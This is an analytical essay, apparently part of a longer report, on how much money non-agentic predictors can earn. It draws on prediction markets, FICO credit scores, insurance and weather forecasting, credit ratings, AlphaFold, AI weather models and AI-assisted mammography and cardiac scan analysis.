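Someone with a good forecast of a market price can trade on it without telling anyone. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz explained why selling it widely is a bad idea. When informed traders expect an asset to do well, they buy it and push up its price, so other traders can learn from the price without paying for the information. As more people buy the information, the price reveals more of it and each buyer's advantage shrinks.

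In their model, traders keep buying the information until it is worth exactly what it costs. Leaving out interest, that happens when:

cost = ln(V_price / V_info) / 2a

V_price is the variance (uncertainty) that remains in the asset's return for someone who sees only the price, V_info is the variance for someone who has the information, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If V_price is twice V_info, a trader will pay up to 0.35/a for the information. If wider sales make the price reveal so much that V_price is only 1.2 times V_info, the trader will pay up to 0.09/a, about a quarter as much.

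Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices must stay somewhat wrong for anyone to earn a return on research. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather it. But prices can only reflect information that someone has gathered, so if nobody had gathered any, someone could profit by doing so.

Some AI forecasters already prefer trading. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Such stories are a poor guide to average returns, because founders who lost money have less reason to mention it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that no model based on opinion polls would have made money against Kalshi's prices in the 2024 US presidential contests, even before fees.

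A better forecast does not guarantee a profit either. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a leaderboard on which every AI trader lost money, although several forecast more accurately than the market. A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can also make a profit. If the true probability of an event is 60%, the market price implies 50%, and a forecaster believes 90%, the forecaster is further from the truth than the market but can still pay 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents on average.

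Gu and colleagues show how to size bets so that a forecaster who beats the market price on a proper scoring rule can expect a profit, provided the market is sufficiently liquid. With the Brier score, the bet is proportional to the gap between forecast and price. In simulations on past prices, bets sized this way returned 29% on the money spent when based on Claude Fable 5's forecasts and 27% when based on GPT-5.6 Sol's. The simulations assumed that trades did not move prices, which becomes less realistic as bets grow. A live test on Kalshi had encouraging results, but it started with only $200 and lasted 26 days.

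A company that makes a predictor could earn money by trading on its predictions without building an agent, because employees could place the trades. But that income would be a poor measure of the benefit to society, since much of a trader's profit comes from other traders' losses.

### When forecasts can command high prices

Exclusive forecasts avoid some of these problems. A seller can supply one trading firm and forbid it by contract to share the forecast. Arrow accepted that legal measures could make information easier to sell, but only partly, because employees change jobs and rivals watch what a firm does. Some forecasts are exclusive by nature. A prediction of when one factory's machine will fail, based on that factory's own data, is of little use to anyone else. It has only one potential customer, but that customer may be large. If the distributor's costs and losses were all a thousand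 times greater, the flood forecast would be worth $4.5 million a week, and a seller who captured 1% of that would receive $45,000 a week.

The law can also create demand for forecasts that don't change the buyer's decision. If the distributor can't open a warehouse without an approved flood assessment, it will pay up to the profit it expects from the warehouse, even if it is already sure the site is safe. The price then depends mainly on how many sellers the regulator approves.

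A seller can also embed the forecast in another product, so that customers never see it. For example, a company could charge the distributor $9,000 a week to take over the flood risk, moving the stock when necessary and paying for any damage. The distributor saves $1,000 a week compared with having no forecast. The company spends an average of $5,500 and keeps $3,500, or 78% of the forecast's value, before its other expenses. The distributor doesn't have to judge the forecast and has nothing to copy except the movement of the trucks. But the company needs people or machines to move the stock, and enough capital to pay $100,000 if a flood comes in a week when the forecast was 3%.

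## Prices paid for forecasts in weather, insurance, credit and finance

Companies have sold predictions for decades, and their financial accounts are the best available evidence of what a predictor might earn. But buyers of a forecast often pay for something besides accuracy. They may want the forecast everyone else uses, or the only one a regulator accepts. The seller may own data nobody else has, or offer someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. An AI with better probabilities would compete only on accuracy.

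### Credit scores

The FICO score, which has no goals and takes no action, is probably the most successful predictor ever sold. Fair Isaac, the American company usually called FICO, uses a formula to turn a person's borrowing history into a number from 300 to 850. A higher number means the person is less likely to fall seriously behind on payments.

According to FICO's *Form 8-K* (2026), revenue from credit scores was $1.24 billion in the nine months to June 2026, up from $857 million a year earlier. With the $311.6 million from the quarter before that period, the total for the twelve months to June 2026 was $1.55 billion. Across the whole company, which also sells software, operating profit was 54% of revenue in the June quarter.

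FICO doesn't own the data behind its scores. Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) collect people's credit histories, run them through FICO's formula and sell the resulting scores to lenders (*some thoughts on FICO*, in the investment newsletter scuttleblurb, 2026). Lenders feed the score and other data into software that helps them decide whether to lend and how much.

In the mortgage market, a fee schedule determines part of that decision. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies backed by the US government, buy many home loans from lenders and charge a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score. The table shows some of the fees in Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) for home purchase loans that cover 75% to 80% of the home's value.

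| Classic FICO score | Fee | Fee on a $400,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| 780 or above | 0.375% | $1,500 |
| 740–759 | 0.875% | $3,500 |
| 720–739 | 1.250% | $5,000 |
| 680–699 | 1.750% | $7,000 |
| 639 or below | 2.750% | $11,000 |

When a borrower's credit score rises from 739 to 740, the lender saves $1,500, which it can pass on to the borrower. Turning the prediction into a price takes only a lookup, with no agent involved, because Fannie Mae asks the same question about every loan.

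### Why mortgage lenders pay for FICO

The price of a mortgage score has roughly doubled. Experian's *Setting The Record Straight* complains that FICO raised its fee from $4.95 to $10. FICO replies that bureaus already charged an average of $10 in 2025, so lenders who buy scores without the bureaus' markup pay no more than before. Both can be right if FICO now collects the part of the price that the bureaus used to keep. (Experian is an interested party, since the bureaus own a competing score.)

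FICO's accounts fit this explanation. Its revenue from mortgage scores rose 97% in the June quarter, while the number of scores grew by only a few percent (Duprey 2026, *Fair Isaac Can't Win for Losing*). In the following quarter, mortgage revenue rose 72% even though volumes fell (Ehsan 2026, *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing*).

Better predictions can't explain the increase, because lenders were mostly buying the same old formula, Classic FICO. FICO's newer formula, Score 10T, also considers how a borrower's debts have changed over about two years. FICO calls it the most predictive score available, but one of its pricing plans includes it free for lenders who buy Classic FICO.

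Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required Classic FICO for more than two decades, so lenders had little choice about using it. The credit bureaus launched a rival, VantageScore, in 2006, but it made little headway, even though the bureaus controlled the data that any credit score needs. *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, published by the housing regulator FHFA, announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would immediately accept VantageScore 4.0 from approved lenders. About 50 lenders used it in a pilot between May and August 2026. According to The Mortgage Reports, it was used for more than 9% of the mortgages that the two companies packaged for investors in those months.

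In September, Fannie Mae opened VantageScore to all lenders, but with a separate fee table shifted by 20 points. A borrower who scored 750 on both systems would be charged $3,500 on the $400,000 loan with FICO and $5,000 with VantageScore. TransUnion charges $0.99 for a VantageScore, so a lender buying one from each of three bureaus at that price would save about $27 compared with FICO at $10 each, far less than the extra $1,500 fee.

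On September 28 the regulator said that both scores would share FICO's table. Although neither formula's accuracy had changed, FICO's shares fell 26.5% the next day, which took almost $5 billion off the company's value.

VantageScore still faces obstacles. Under Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026), lenders must use Classic FICO when a person rather than software assesses the loan. Mortgage insurers must hold assets in proportion to their risk, and Fannie Mae's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) added the new factors needed to apply that rule to VantageScore loans.

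FICO uses the same point to sell its product, arguing that regulators, insurers and rating agencies based their capital requirements on how Classic FICO performed in the 2008 recession, so anyone holding loans scored by its competitor will probably need more capital. It also promises that a lender's score will be the same in 20 years. A company that trains a better predictor every few months would struggle to make that promise.

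FICO has also found a way to charge for copies. A mortgage score passes from the lender to insurers, investors and rating agencies, who all benefit from it. Under an alternative plan, the lender pays $4.95 per score plus $33 if the loan goes ahead, and FICO justifies the $33 by the score's usefulness to those later readers. FICO's terms apply the $33 per borrower and per score, so the plan costs the same as the $10 price when:

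$4.95 + $33q = $10, or q ≈ 15%

Here q is the share of scores that lead to a loan. The $33 payment depends on whether the loan is completed, not on whether the prediction is correct, so FICO collects it even if the borrower soon stops paying.

If competition pushed the price of every mortgage score from $10 to $0.99, FICO's revenue from these scores would fall by 90%, from about $285 million in the June quarter to $28 million for the same number of scores. FICO reports no significant loss of customers so far. It is now negotiating mortgage score prices with each customer and has declined to forecast its revenue for the next year.

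A company selling a general AI predictor would have to get credit histories from bureaus that sell their own score, then persuade a regulator to accept its score. It would then face a competitor that already charges 99 cents. It may have a better chance with lenders that keep their loans and can use any score they trust. For them, even a small reduction in defaults could be worth far more than $10 a loan.

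### Insurance data and catastrophe models

An insurer has to set a price before it knows what a policy will cost. Verisk, an American data company, collects records of policies and claims from many insurers and estimates future losses for each kind of risk. Insurers add their own expenses and profit, and their software then quotes a price to the customer. Where states regulate insurance prices, Verisk also files its estimates with the regulator, so each insurer doesn't have to justify its own estimates from scratch.

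Verisk reported revenue of $2.88 billion for 2024, up 7.5% from 2023. This includes sales of standard policy wording, fraud detection and software that estimates repair costs, as well as forecasts. Most customers pay by subscription, so there is no public price per forecast. Verisk's total revenue is less than 0.3% of the roughly $1 trillion that American property and casualty insurers collect in premiums each year.

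The pooled records are hard to replace. A small insurer may see only a few house fires a year, too few to tell whether one type of roof is riskier than another. An AI company could build a better statistical model and still lose to Verisk because it lacks the data. It could sell the model to Verisk, but Verisk would decide how much of the value to pass on.

Even when insurers pool their claims, they have too few from hurricanes and earthquakes to estimate future losses. Catastrophe models simulate many thousands of possible years and count how often losses exceed a given amount. Insurers use the results to set prices and to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. The main vendors include Verisk and Moody's, which bought the modeling company RMS for about $2 billion in 2021.

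Buyers can hardly check forecasts of rare disasters. If one model puts the risk of a ruinous hurricane at 1% a year and another at 2%, the chance of 20 years without one is 82% under the first model and 67% under the second. Two decades without such a hurricane would therefore be weak evidence of which model is better, so buyers rely on other signs of quality. In Florida, a state commission reviews hurricane models, and insurers use the ones it accepts to support their requests for higher prices. A new AI model might be more accurate from the first day, but its seller would have no quick way to prove it.

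### Private weather forecasts

The US National Weather Service costs taxpayers more than $1 billion a year and gives its forecasts free to anyone, including companies that resell them. Private forecasters can therefore charge only for what they add to the free forecasts.

Plain weather forecasts sell for very little. OpenWeather, a British company that supplies weather data to other companies' apps, has charged $0.0015 per request after the first 1,000 each day, or $1,500 per million paid requests.

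Forecasts for a particular business earn more than general ones. Weathernews, a listed Japanese company, advises shipping lines on routes that avoid storms and save fuel, though the captain decides where to steer. It also serves airlines, broadcasters and the public. Its sales were about ¥22 billion (roughly $150 million) in the year to May 2024. Its staff watch voyages around the clock, so customers are also paying for someone to call when the weather changes.

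Consumer weather forecasts depend heavily on advertising revenue. In early 2024, IBM sold The Weather Company, which runs one of the world's most visited weather sites and also sells forecasts to businesses, for $1.1 billion. That is less than FICO's credit scores now bring in each year.

More accurate forecasts would certainly help shipping lines and farmers. But if a public agency adopts the same methods, its free forecast improves too.

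### Credit ratings and private trading

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a company or government will repay its debts. Investors read the rating, but the borrower usually pays for it. This means the rating agency doesn't lose sales when investors share copies, because it has already been paid, but it also gives the agency a reason to please the borrower.

S&P Global earned about $4.4 billion from ratings in 2024 and Moody's about $3.8 billion. Investors often apply simple rules to these forecasts, as lenders do to credit scores. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain rating, and some have to sell a bond if it falls below that rating. A borrower will pay for a rating if those funds would otherwise refuse to buy its bonds or demand higher interest.

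The agencies' record suggests that accuracy matters much less than this. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. S&P later paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million. Both still dominate the business. Their revenue depends more on the volume of borrowing. Moody's income from ratings fell by more than a quarter in 2022, when rising interest rates discouraged borrowers from issuing bonds, and by 2024 had only returned to its 2021 level.

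Investors with a better forecast than the agencies' can keep it private and trade on it. The best-known example is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman estimates that the fund's trading made more than $100 billion between 1988 and 2018. Renaissance doesn't sell its predictions, and it eventually stopped managing outsiders' money in the fund.

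Jane Street, a trading firm with about 3,000 employees, made $20.5 billion in net trading revenue in 2024, two and a half times what S&P and Moody's together earned from ratings. That figure is a poor measure of what its forecasts are worth, because Jane Street also earns money by standing ready to buy and sell, which takes capital, fast computers and willingness to bear losses. Its programs place most trades without a person approving each one. A company that only made forecasts could sell them to such a firm, but the firm would keep most of the profit.

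### Fees on prediction markets

Anyone can read a prediction market's probabilities for free. Kalshi makes its money from traders, who buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Its standard fee in 2025, before rounding, was:

fee per contract = $0.07 × P × (1 − P)

Kalshi charges traders a fee of 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and 0.63 cents on a 90-cent one. The fee doesn't depend on how useful the probability is. Kalshi earns nothing from someone who uses its price to make a million-dollar decision but doesn't trade.

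According to press estimates, the prediction market Kalshi collected about $260 million in fees in 2025, nearly 90% of it from sports. Few people need a calibrated probability that one football team will beat another, so most of these fees look like payment for betting. Some traders use prediction markets as insurance, for example against a change in interest rates, but they are buying a payout as well as information.

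Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor, offers a better test of demand for the probabilities themselves. It charged no fee on most trades until at least the end of 2025. In October 2025, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket and to distribute its data to financial firms. If those firms pay well for the data, that would be good evidence of a market for probabilities about general events. The investment alone is not good evidence, because Intercontinental Exchange may expect to profit from more trading.

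### AI forecasters

Recent contests support Alexander's view that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won the contest, which is open to both people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that.

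This is remarkable progress, but contests reward little besides accuracy. Everyone gets the same question, the organizers determine the answer, and no entrant needs private data or a regulator's approval. A company that wants to know whether its largest customer will leave has to supply its own records to the AI, and may never ask a similar question again.

There is little evidence that AI forecasting companies earn much yet. Most are young and privately owned. Aaru, one of the most highly valued companies in a related business, simulates groups of people to predict how customers or voters will respond. TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that investors had bought some of its shares at a $1 billion valuation, while its annual recurring revenue was below $10 million. Those investors were paying for future sales, though Aaru may have grown a lot since then.

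Prices are also a problem. At the $8 that Alexander paid for an AI forecast, a company would need to sell about 194 million forecasts a year to match FICO's revenue from scores, and 3 billion to match the $24 billion a year that Menlo Ventures estimates for AI developers' own coding agents. A machine could easily produce that many, but few people have enough decisions worth an $8 forecast, so sales on that scale would have to come from software that requests probabilities automatically, as mortgage lenders' systems do.

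### Forecasting revenue beside agent revenue

The agent figure below is Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue of $27 billion, multiplied by four to annualize it and then by 34% to 55%, the most likely range for agents' share of that revenue.

| Business | Annual revenue | Period | What buyers mainly pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO scores | $1.55 billion | Year to June 2026 | Common standard, regulatory acceptance |
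| Verisk | $2.88 billion | 2024 | Pooled data, regulatory acceptance |
| Weathernews | About $0.15 billion | Year to May 2024 | Tailored advice, staff on call |
| S&P and Moody's ratings | About $8.2 billion | 2024 | Common standard, access to investors |
| Kalshi | About $0.26 billion | 2025 | Betting |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents | $37–59 billion | Third quarter of 2026, times four | Work done |

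The listed forecasting businesses have about $13 billion in combined revenue, and agents at Anthropic and OpenAI bring in roughly three to four and a half times as much. The comparison is rough because the list leaves out many sellers of forecasts and includes revenue from products that don't predict anything. The agent figure is also based on the current pace of revenue. Applying the same agent shares to the $56 billion that the two companies took in during the first nine months of 2026 gives $19 billion to $31 billion, which is probably too high because agents' share was likely smaller early in the year.

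Most forecasting revenue comes from mature businesses. Verisk grew 7.5% in 2024, while OpenAI's total revenue grew nearly 50% in a single quarter. FICO's scores are an exception. Their revenue grew 45% in the nine months to June 2026, but mainly because FICO raised its prices, which it can't keep doing for long when a competitor charges 99 cents. Kalshi has also been growing quickly, mostly by attracting people who bet on sports.

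Forecasting compares better on profit. FICO made an operating profit of about $1 billion in those nine months, while Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter alone. FICO's profit is high partly because its formula is cheap to maintain. The company spent $158 million on research and development in the same period, including work on its software. A frontier AI model costs billions, so paying for a predictor of that size would take several businesses as profitable as FICO.

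## Protein, weather and medical-imaging models that predict without acting

Bengio and colleagues expect a predictor to bring large benefits in science and medicine. Specialized AI models already make predictions in those fields without acting, and their developers trained them to match measurements rather than please users. Models of proteins, weather and medical scans are among the best-documented examples.

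### A protein's shape from its sequence

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts it from the sequence of amino acids.

The software first searches databases for similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often has to be offset at the other. A neural network uses such clues to estimate the relative position of each pair of amino acids. It then turns the estimates into 3D coordinates and refines them over several rounds.

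Each amino acid also gets a confidence score from 0 to 100. This is the model's estimate of how closely its prediction would match a laboratory measurement. To calculate the true score, researchers take the distances between the amino acid and its neighbors, then work out what share of them the model got right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). If the shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is their average:

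(60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 ≈ 84

A score of 84 doesn't mean an 84% chance that the prediction is right. But researchers can check the scores much as they would check probabilities, by comparing predicted scores with true ones across many proteins.

Researchers can tell from the scores which parts of a prediction to distrust. When DeepMind ran AlphaFold on human proteins, 58% of the amino acids scored above 70 and 36% scored above 90. Many of the others belong to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with laboratory data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* and found substantial errors in about 10% of even the highest-confidence predictions.

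### What the free database is worth

DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a public research institute, provide AlphaFold's protein structure predictions for free. TechBriefly's *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions* (2026) reports that 3 million researchers in 190 countries have used the database, and that more than a third of users are in low- and middle-income countries.

Google DeepMind estimates that AlphaFold has potentially saved hundreds of millions of years of research. That is plausible only if almost every prediction replaced a laboratory measurement, but nobody would have measured most of the 200 million structures. A predicted structure, like a flood forecast, is useful only if it changes what someone does. Google DeepMind also quotes John McGeehan, former head of a British center for enzyme research, saying that AlphaFold did in a weekend what had taken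 his team months and years. Laboratories can use such predictions to choose which enzymes to make and test, but they still have to make and test them.

Paper counts are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 35,000 papers cite AlphaFold and that more than 200,000 use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. The second count is larger, so it must use a looser standard than citation.

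The same article summarizes better evidence from the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. Researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new protein structures measured in the laboratory. Prediction therefore seems to have helped people do more experiments rather than replacing them. But some of the difference may be because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner.

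The database earns no revenue, and it depends on decades of public spending. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of laboratory measurements. The archive's managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing the training data would cost about $17 billion.

### What Isomorphic Labs has been paid

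Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with this technology. Its software predicts how a possible drug fits into a protein and how tightly it binds, which helps chemists choose the few compounds worth testing in a laboratory from a very large number. Isomorphic Labs reported in February 2026 that the software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, on a hard test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins. Unlike the AlphaFold database, the software is not free.

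Announcements about the company often combine money it has received with money it may never get. The table separates the two, using the terms of the company's two deals with drug companies from January 2024 and the investment total in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials* (2026).

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly, upfront | $45 million | Due on signing |
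| Novartis, upfront | $37.5 million | Due on signing |
| Eli Lilly, milestones | Up to $1.7 billion | Only if the work succeeds |
| Novartis, milestones | Up to $1.2 billion | Only if the work succeeds |
| Investors, 2025–2026 | $7.7 billion | Raised, but not revenue |

The upfront payments make up less than 3% of the two deals' advertised value. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If the full $2.9 billion in milestone payments depended on approval, the expected payout at those odds would be about $290 million. Some milestones are paid before approval, but a drug that has not yet entered trials has worse odds than one in ten.

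Isomorphic's drugs have not been tested in people, so no one can yet measure whether they benefit patients. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results and said it was moving its first drugs towards trials. Two days later, it announced a research partnership with the drug company MSD (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

Isomorphic has nevertheless received the two largest cash infusions in biotech this year, according to Jensen (2026) in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*. This shows that private investors will fund a predictor on a large scale if its owner can also own what people make with it. A drug patent solves much of the copying problem that Arrow described, because a rival who learns the formula still can't sell the drug.

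The investment is weaker evidence that predictions alone would sell. Isomorphic, the best-funded company to build on AlphaFold, employs chemists and biologists to turn predictions into drug candidates, and it said in its funding announcement that it combines its models with "proprietary agents".

### Stepping the atmosphere forward

Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move, a few minutes at a time. GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Its input is the weather now and six hours ago, and its output is the weather six hours from now:

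weather(t + 6 hours) = f(weather(t), weather(t − 6 hours))

The software describes the weather at each of about a million points around the globe with 227 numbers, such as temperature and wind at various heights. It feeds each output back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of global weather data. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compared it with the best physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different weather variables, altitudes and numbers of days ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialized chip, while the physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

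GraphCast gives a single forecast without probabilities, and it was trained to minimize squared error, which favors blurred forecasts that average the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 20 mm of rain on a town or miss it completely. A forecast of 10 mm is always wrong by 10 mm, for a squared error of 100. A forecast of 20 mm is right half the time and wrong by 20 mm the other half, for an average squared error of 200. A model trained to minimize squared error will therefore forecast 10 mm, even though the town will get either 20 mm or none.

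Ensemble models avoid this by producing many forecasts. DeepMind's GenCast starts from random noise and gradually turns it into one plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process in 12-hour steps up to 15 days ahead. Different noise produces a different forecast. If 15 of 50 forecasts have heavy rain over a farm, the forecast probability of heavy rain there is 30%. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) found GenCast more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures. Each forecast took about eight minutes on one chip.

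ECMWF trained its own AI ensemble with a version of a proper scoring rule called the continuous ranked probability score. If x and x′ are two random draws from the forecast and y is what happens, the score is:

average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

A lower score is better. The first part penalizes forecasts that are far from the outcome, and the second lowers the score of forecasts that are spread over a range of outcomes. In the storm example, whether or not it rains, a forecast of 10 mm scores 10, and a forecast that gives equal chances to 0 and 20 mm scores 10 − 5, or 5. A model therefore scores better when it reports the real uncertainty.

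### Public forecasts and the farmers who use them

ECMWF began running a single-forecast AI model operationally in February 2025 and added its AI ensemble in July. It reported that AI forecasts were up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. The US National Weather Service introduced its own AI models in December 2025. One of them, built on GraphCast, uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the agency's main physics-based model. Its first version predicted the paths of tropical storms better at long range, but their strength less well.

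Neither agency has replaced its physics-based models. The AI models need an accurate picture of the current weather to start from, and both agencies use physics-based models to build that picture from satellite and ground observations. The computing savings don't reduce the cost of satellites. AI models can also be less accurate for weather outside their training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and similar models. Newer AI models may have narrowed that gap.

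Farmers who sow too early can lose their seed if the rain starts and then stops, so better forecasts can be worth a lot to them. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. The forecasts looked up to four weeks ahead and combined ECMWF's AI model with one from Google.

The best evidence that farmers gain from forecasts comes from older ones made without these models. In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) studied the Indian government's monsoon forecasts. Farmers adjusted how much they invested in planting in response to the forecasts where these had a good record, and ignored them elsewhere. Those who used accurate forecasts earned higher profits on average, though their profits varied more from year to year.

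*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial of monsoon forecasts in 250 Indian villages. Farmers whose forecast was worse than they had expected planted less land, and those whose forecast was better spent more on inputs such as seed and fertilizer. These results are more encouraging than those of the Kenyan trial of business advice, perhaps because a monsoon date bears on one familiar decision.

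If the 2025 messages were worth only a hypothetical $5 to each farmer, the total benefit would be $190 million, but the farmers paid nothing for them. Private forecasters such as Weathernews earn only a small part of what weather prediction is worth.

### Screening mammograms in Sweden

In much of Europe, two radiologists examine every mammogram, although very few show cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German screening program, describes a shortage of radiologists, who interpret hundreds of images a week.

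A Swedish trial tested whether AI could reduce the work of reading mammograms. The software, Transpara, gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists then decided which women to call back for more tests. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

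A trial of AI-supported mammography screening randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added two years of follow-up.

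| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. In earlier results from the first 80,033 women, the difference in detection was just short of statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

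Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings, so a fall in their number would suggest that the AI catches dangerous cancers earlier. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did.

The higher sensitivity needs some care for the same reason. Sensitivity is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening finds, and the rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without:

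with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, rather than the 11 fewer found afterwards. The AI group had 65 more diagnoses in total, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra diagnoses must be cancers that ordinary screening would have found later or that would never have caused harm. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That seems reasonable, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

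The reduction in work is easier to value. The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings. Assuming a radiologist does 50 readings an hour and costs $150 an hour, the savings come to about $145,000, or $2.74 per woman screened. A seller who charged more than that would have to persuade the health service to pay for better detection as well. People may pay more for detection than a health service pays to save time. In the US, the imaging chain RadNet has charged women about $40 for an AI-assisted reading.

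Transpara outputs only a score, but under the trial's rule that score sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, without anyone approving each assignment. As with the distributor's port-booking program, no agent was needed.

### What a scan analysis earns

A medical predictor can command a high price. One example is Heartflow, an American company that went public in August 2025 and sells predictions about the heart.

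A hospital sends Heartflow a CT scan of a patient's coronary arteries, the vessels that supply the heart. AI software builds a 3D model of the arteries, and Heartflow's analysts check it and correct it where necessary. The software then simulates the blood flow and estimates fractional flow reserve at every point in the main arteries:

fractional flow reserve = pressure beyond a narrowing / pressure before it

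If the pressure falls from 96 to 72 units, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 0.80 or below suggests the patient may need a procedure to restore flow. Doctors can check the prediction directly by threading a wire into the artery and measuring the ratio. In a Heartflow-sponsored trial of 254 patients, the software was right for 86% of arteries, compared with 65% for the scan alone, according to Heartflow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025.

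A larger company-sponsored trial, with 2,103 patients, compared usual care with a CT scan followed by Heartflow's analysis. The scan and analysis led to 69% fewer invasive examinations that found nothing to treat, though some of that improvement may come from the scan rather than the AI. Heartflow estimates from its own analysis of the trial that the approach raised hospitals' net revenue from the rooms used for these procedures by 20%, because more of the patients sent there needed treatment. Hospitals can therefore profit directly from the prediction, and insurers may save money on unnecessary examinations.

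Heartflow charges the hospital each time a doctor opens an analysis, and the hospital bills the patient's insurer. This works only if the insurer has agreed to pay, which in the US largely depends on whether the service has a billing code, a number that identifies it on a claim. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Heartflow's blood-flow analysis in November 2014, but its permanent billing code took effect only in January 2024. In October 2022, the FDA cleared a newer Heartflow product that measures plaque, the fatty deposits that narrow arteries. That product got its permanent code in January 2026.

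The code largely determines what a hospital can collect. AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis* reports that in 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, pays $950.50 for AI plaque analysis in hospital outpatient departments and over $1,000 in doctors' offices. Caristo competes with Heartflow, and its product uses the same code. A more accurate analysis doesn't earn the hospital a larger payment, so accuracy helps a seller win customers but barely raises the price. Like FICO, the seller of a medical predictor benefits greatly once an institution has accepted its product.

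Heartflow (2026) reported revenue of $176.0 million for 2025, up 40%, and a net loss of $116.8 million. Accounting charges tied to its share price made up $43.9 million of the loss. Producing the analyses cost $41 million, while sales and administration cost $134 million, twice as much as research and development. Heartflow spends much of its money getting doctors and insurers to use its predictions.

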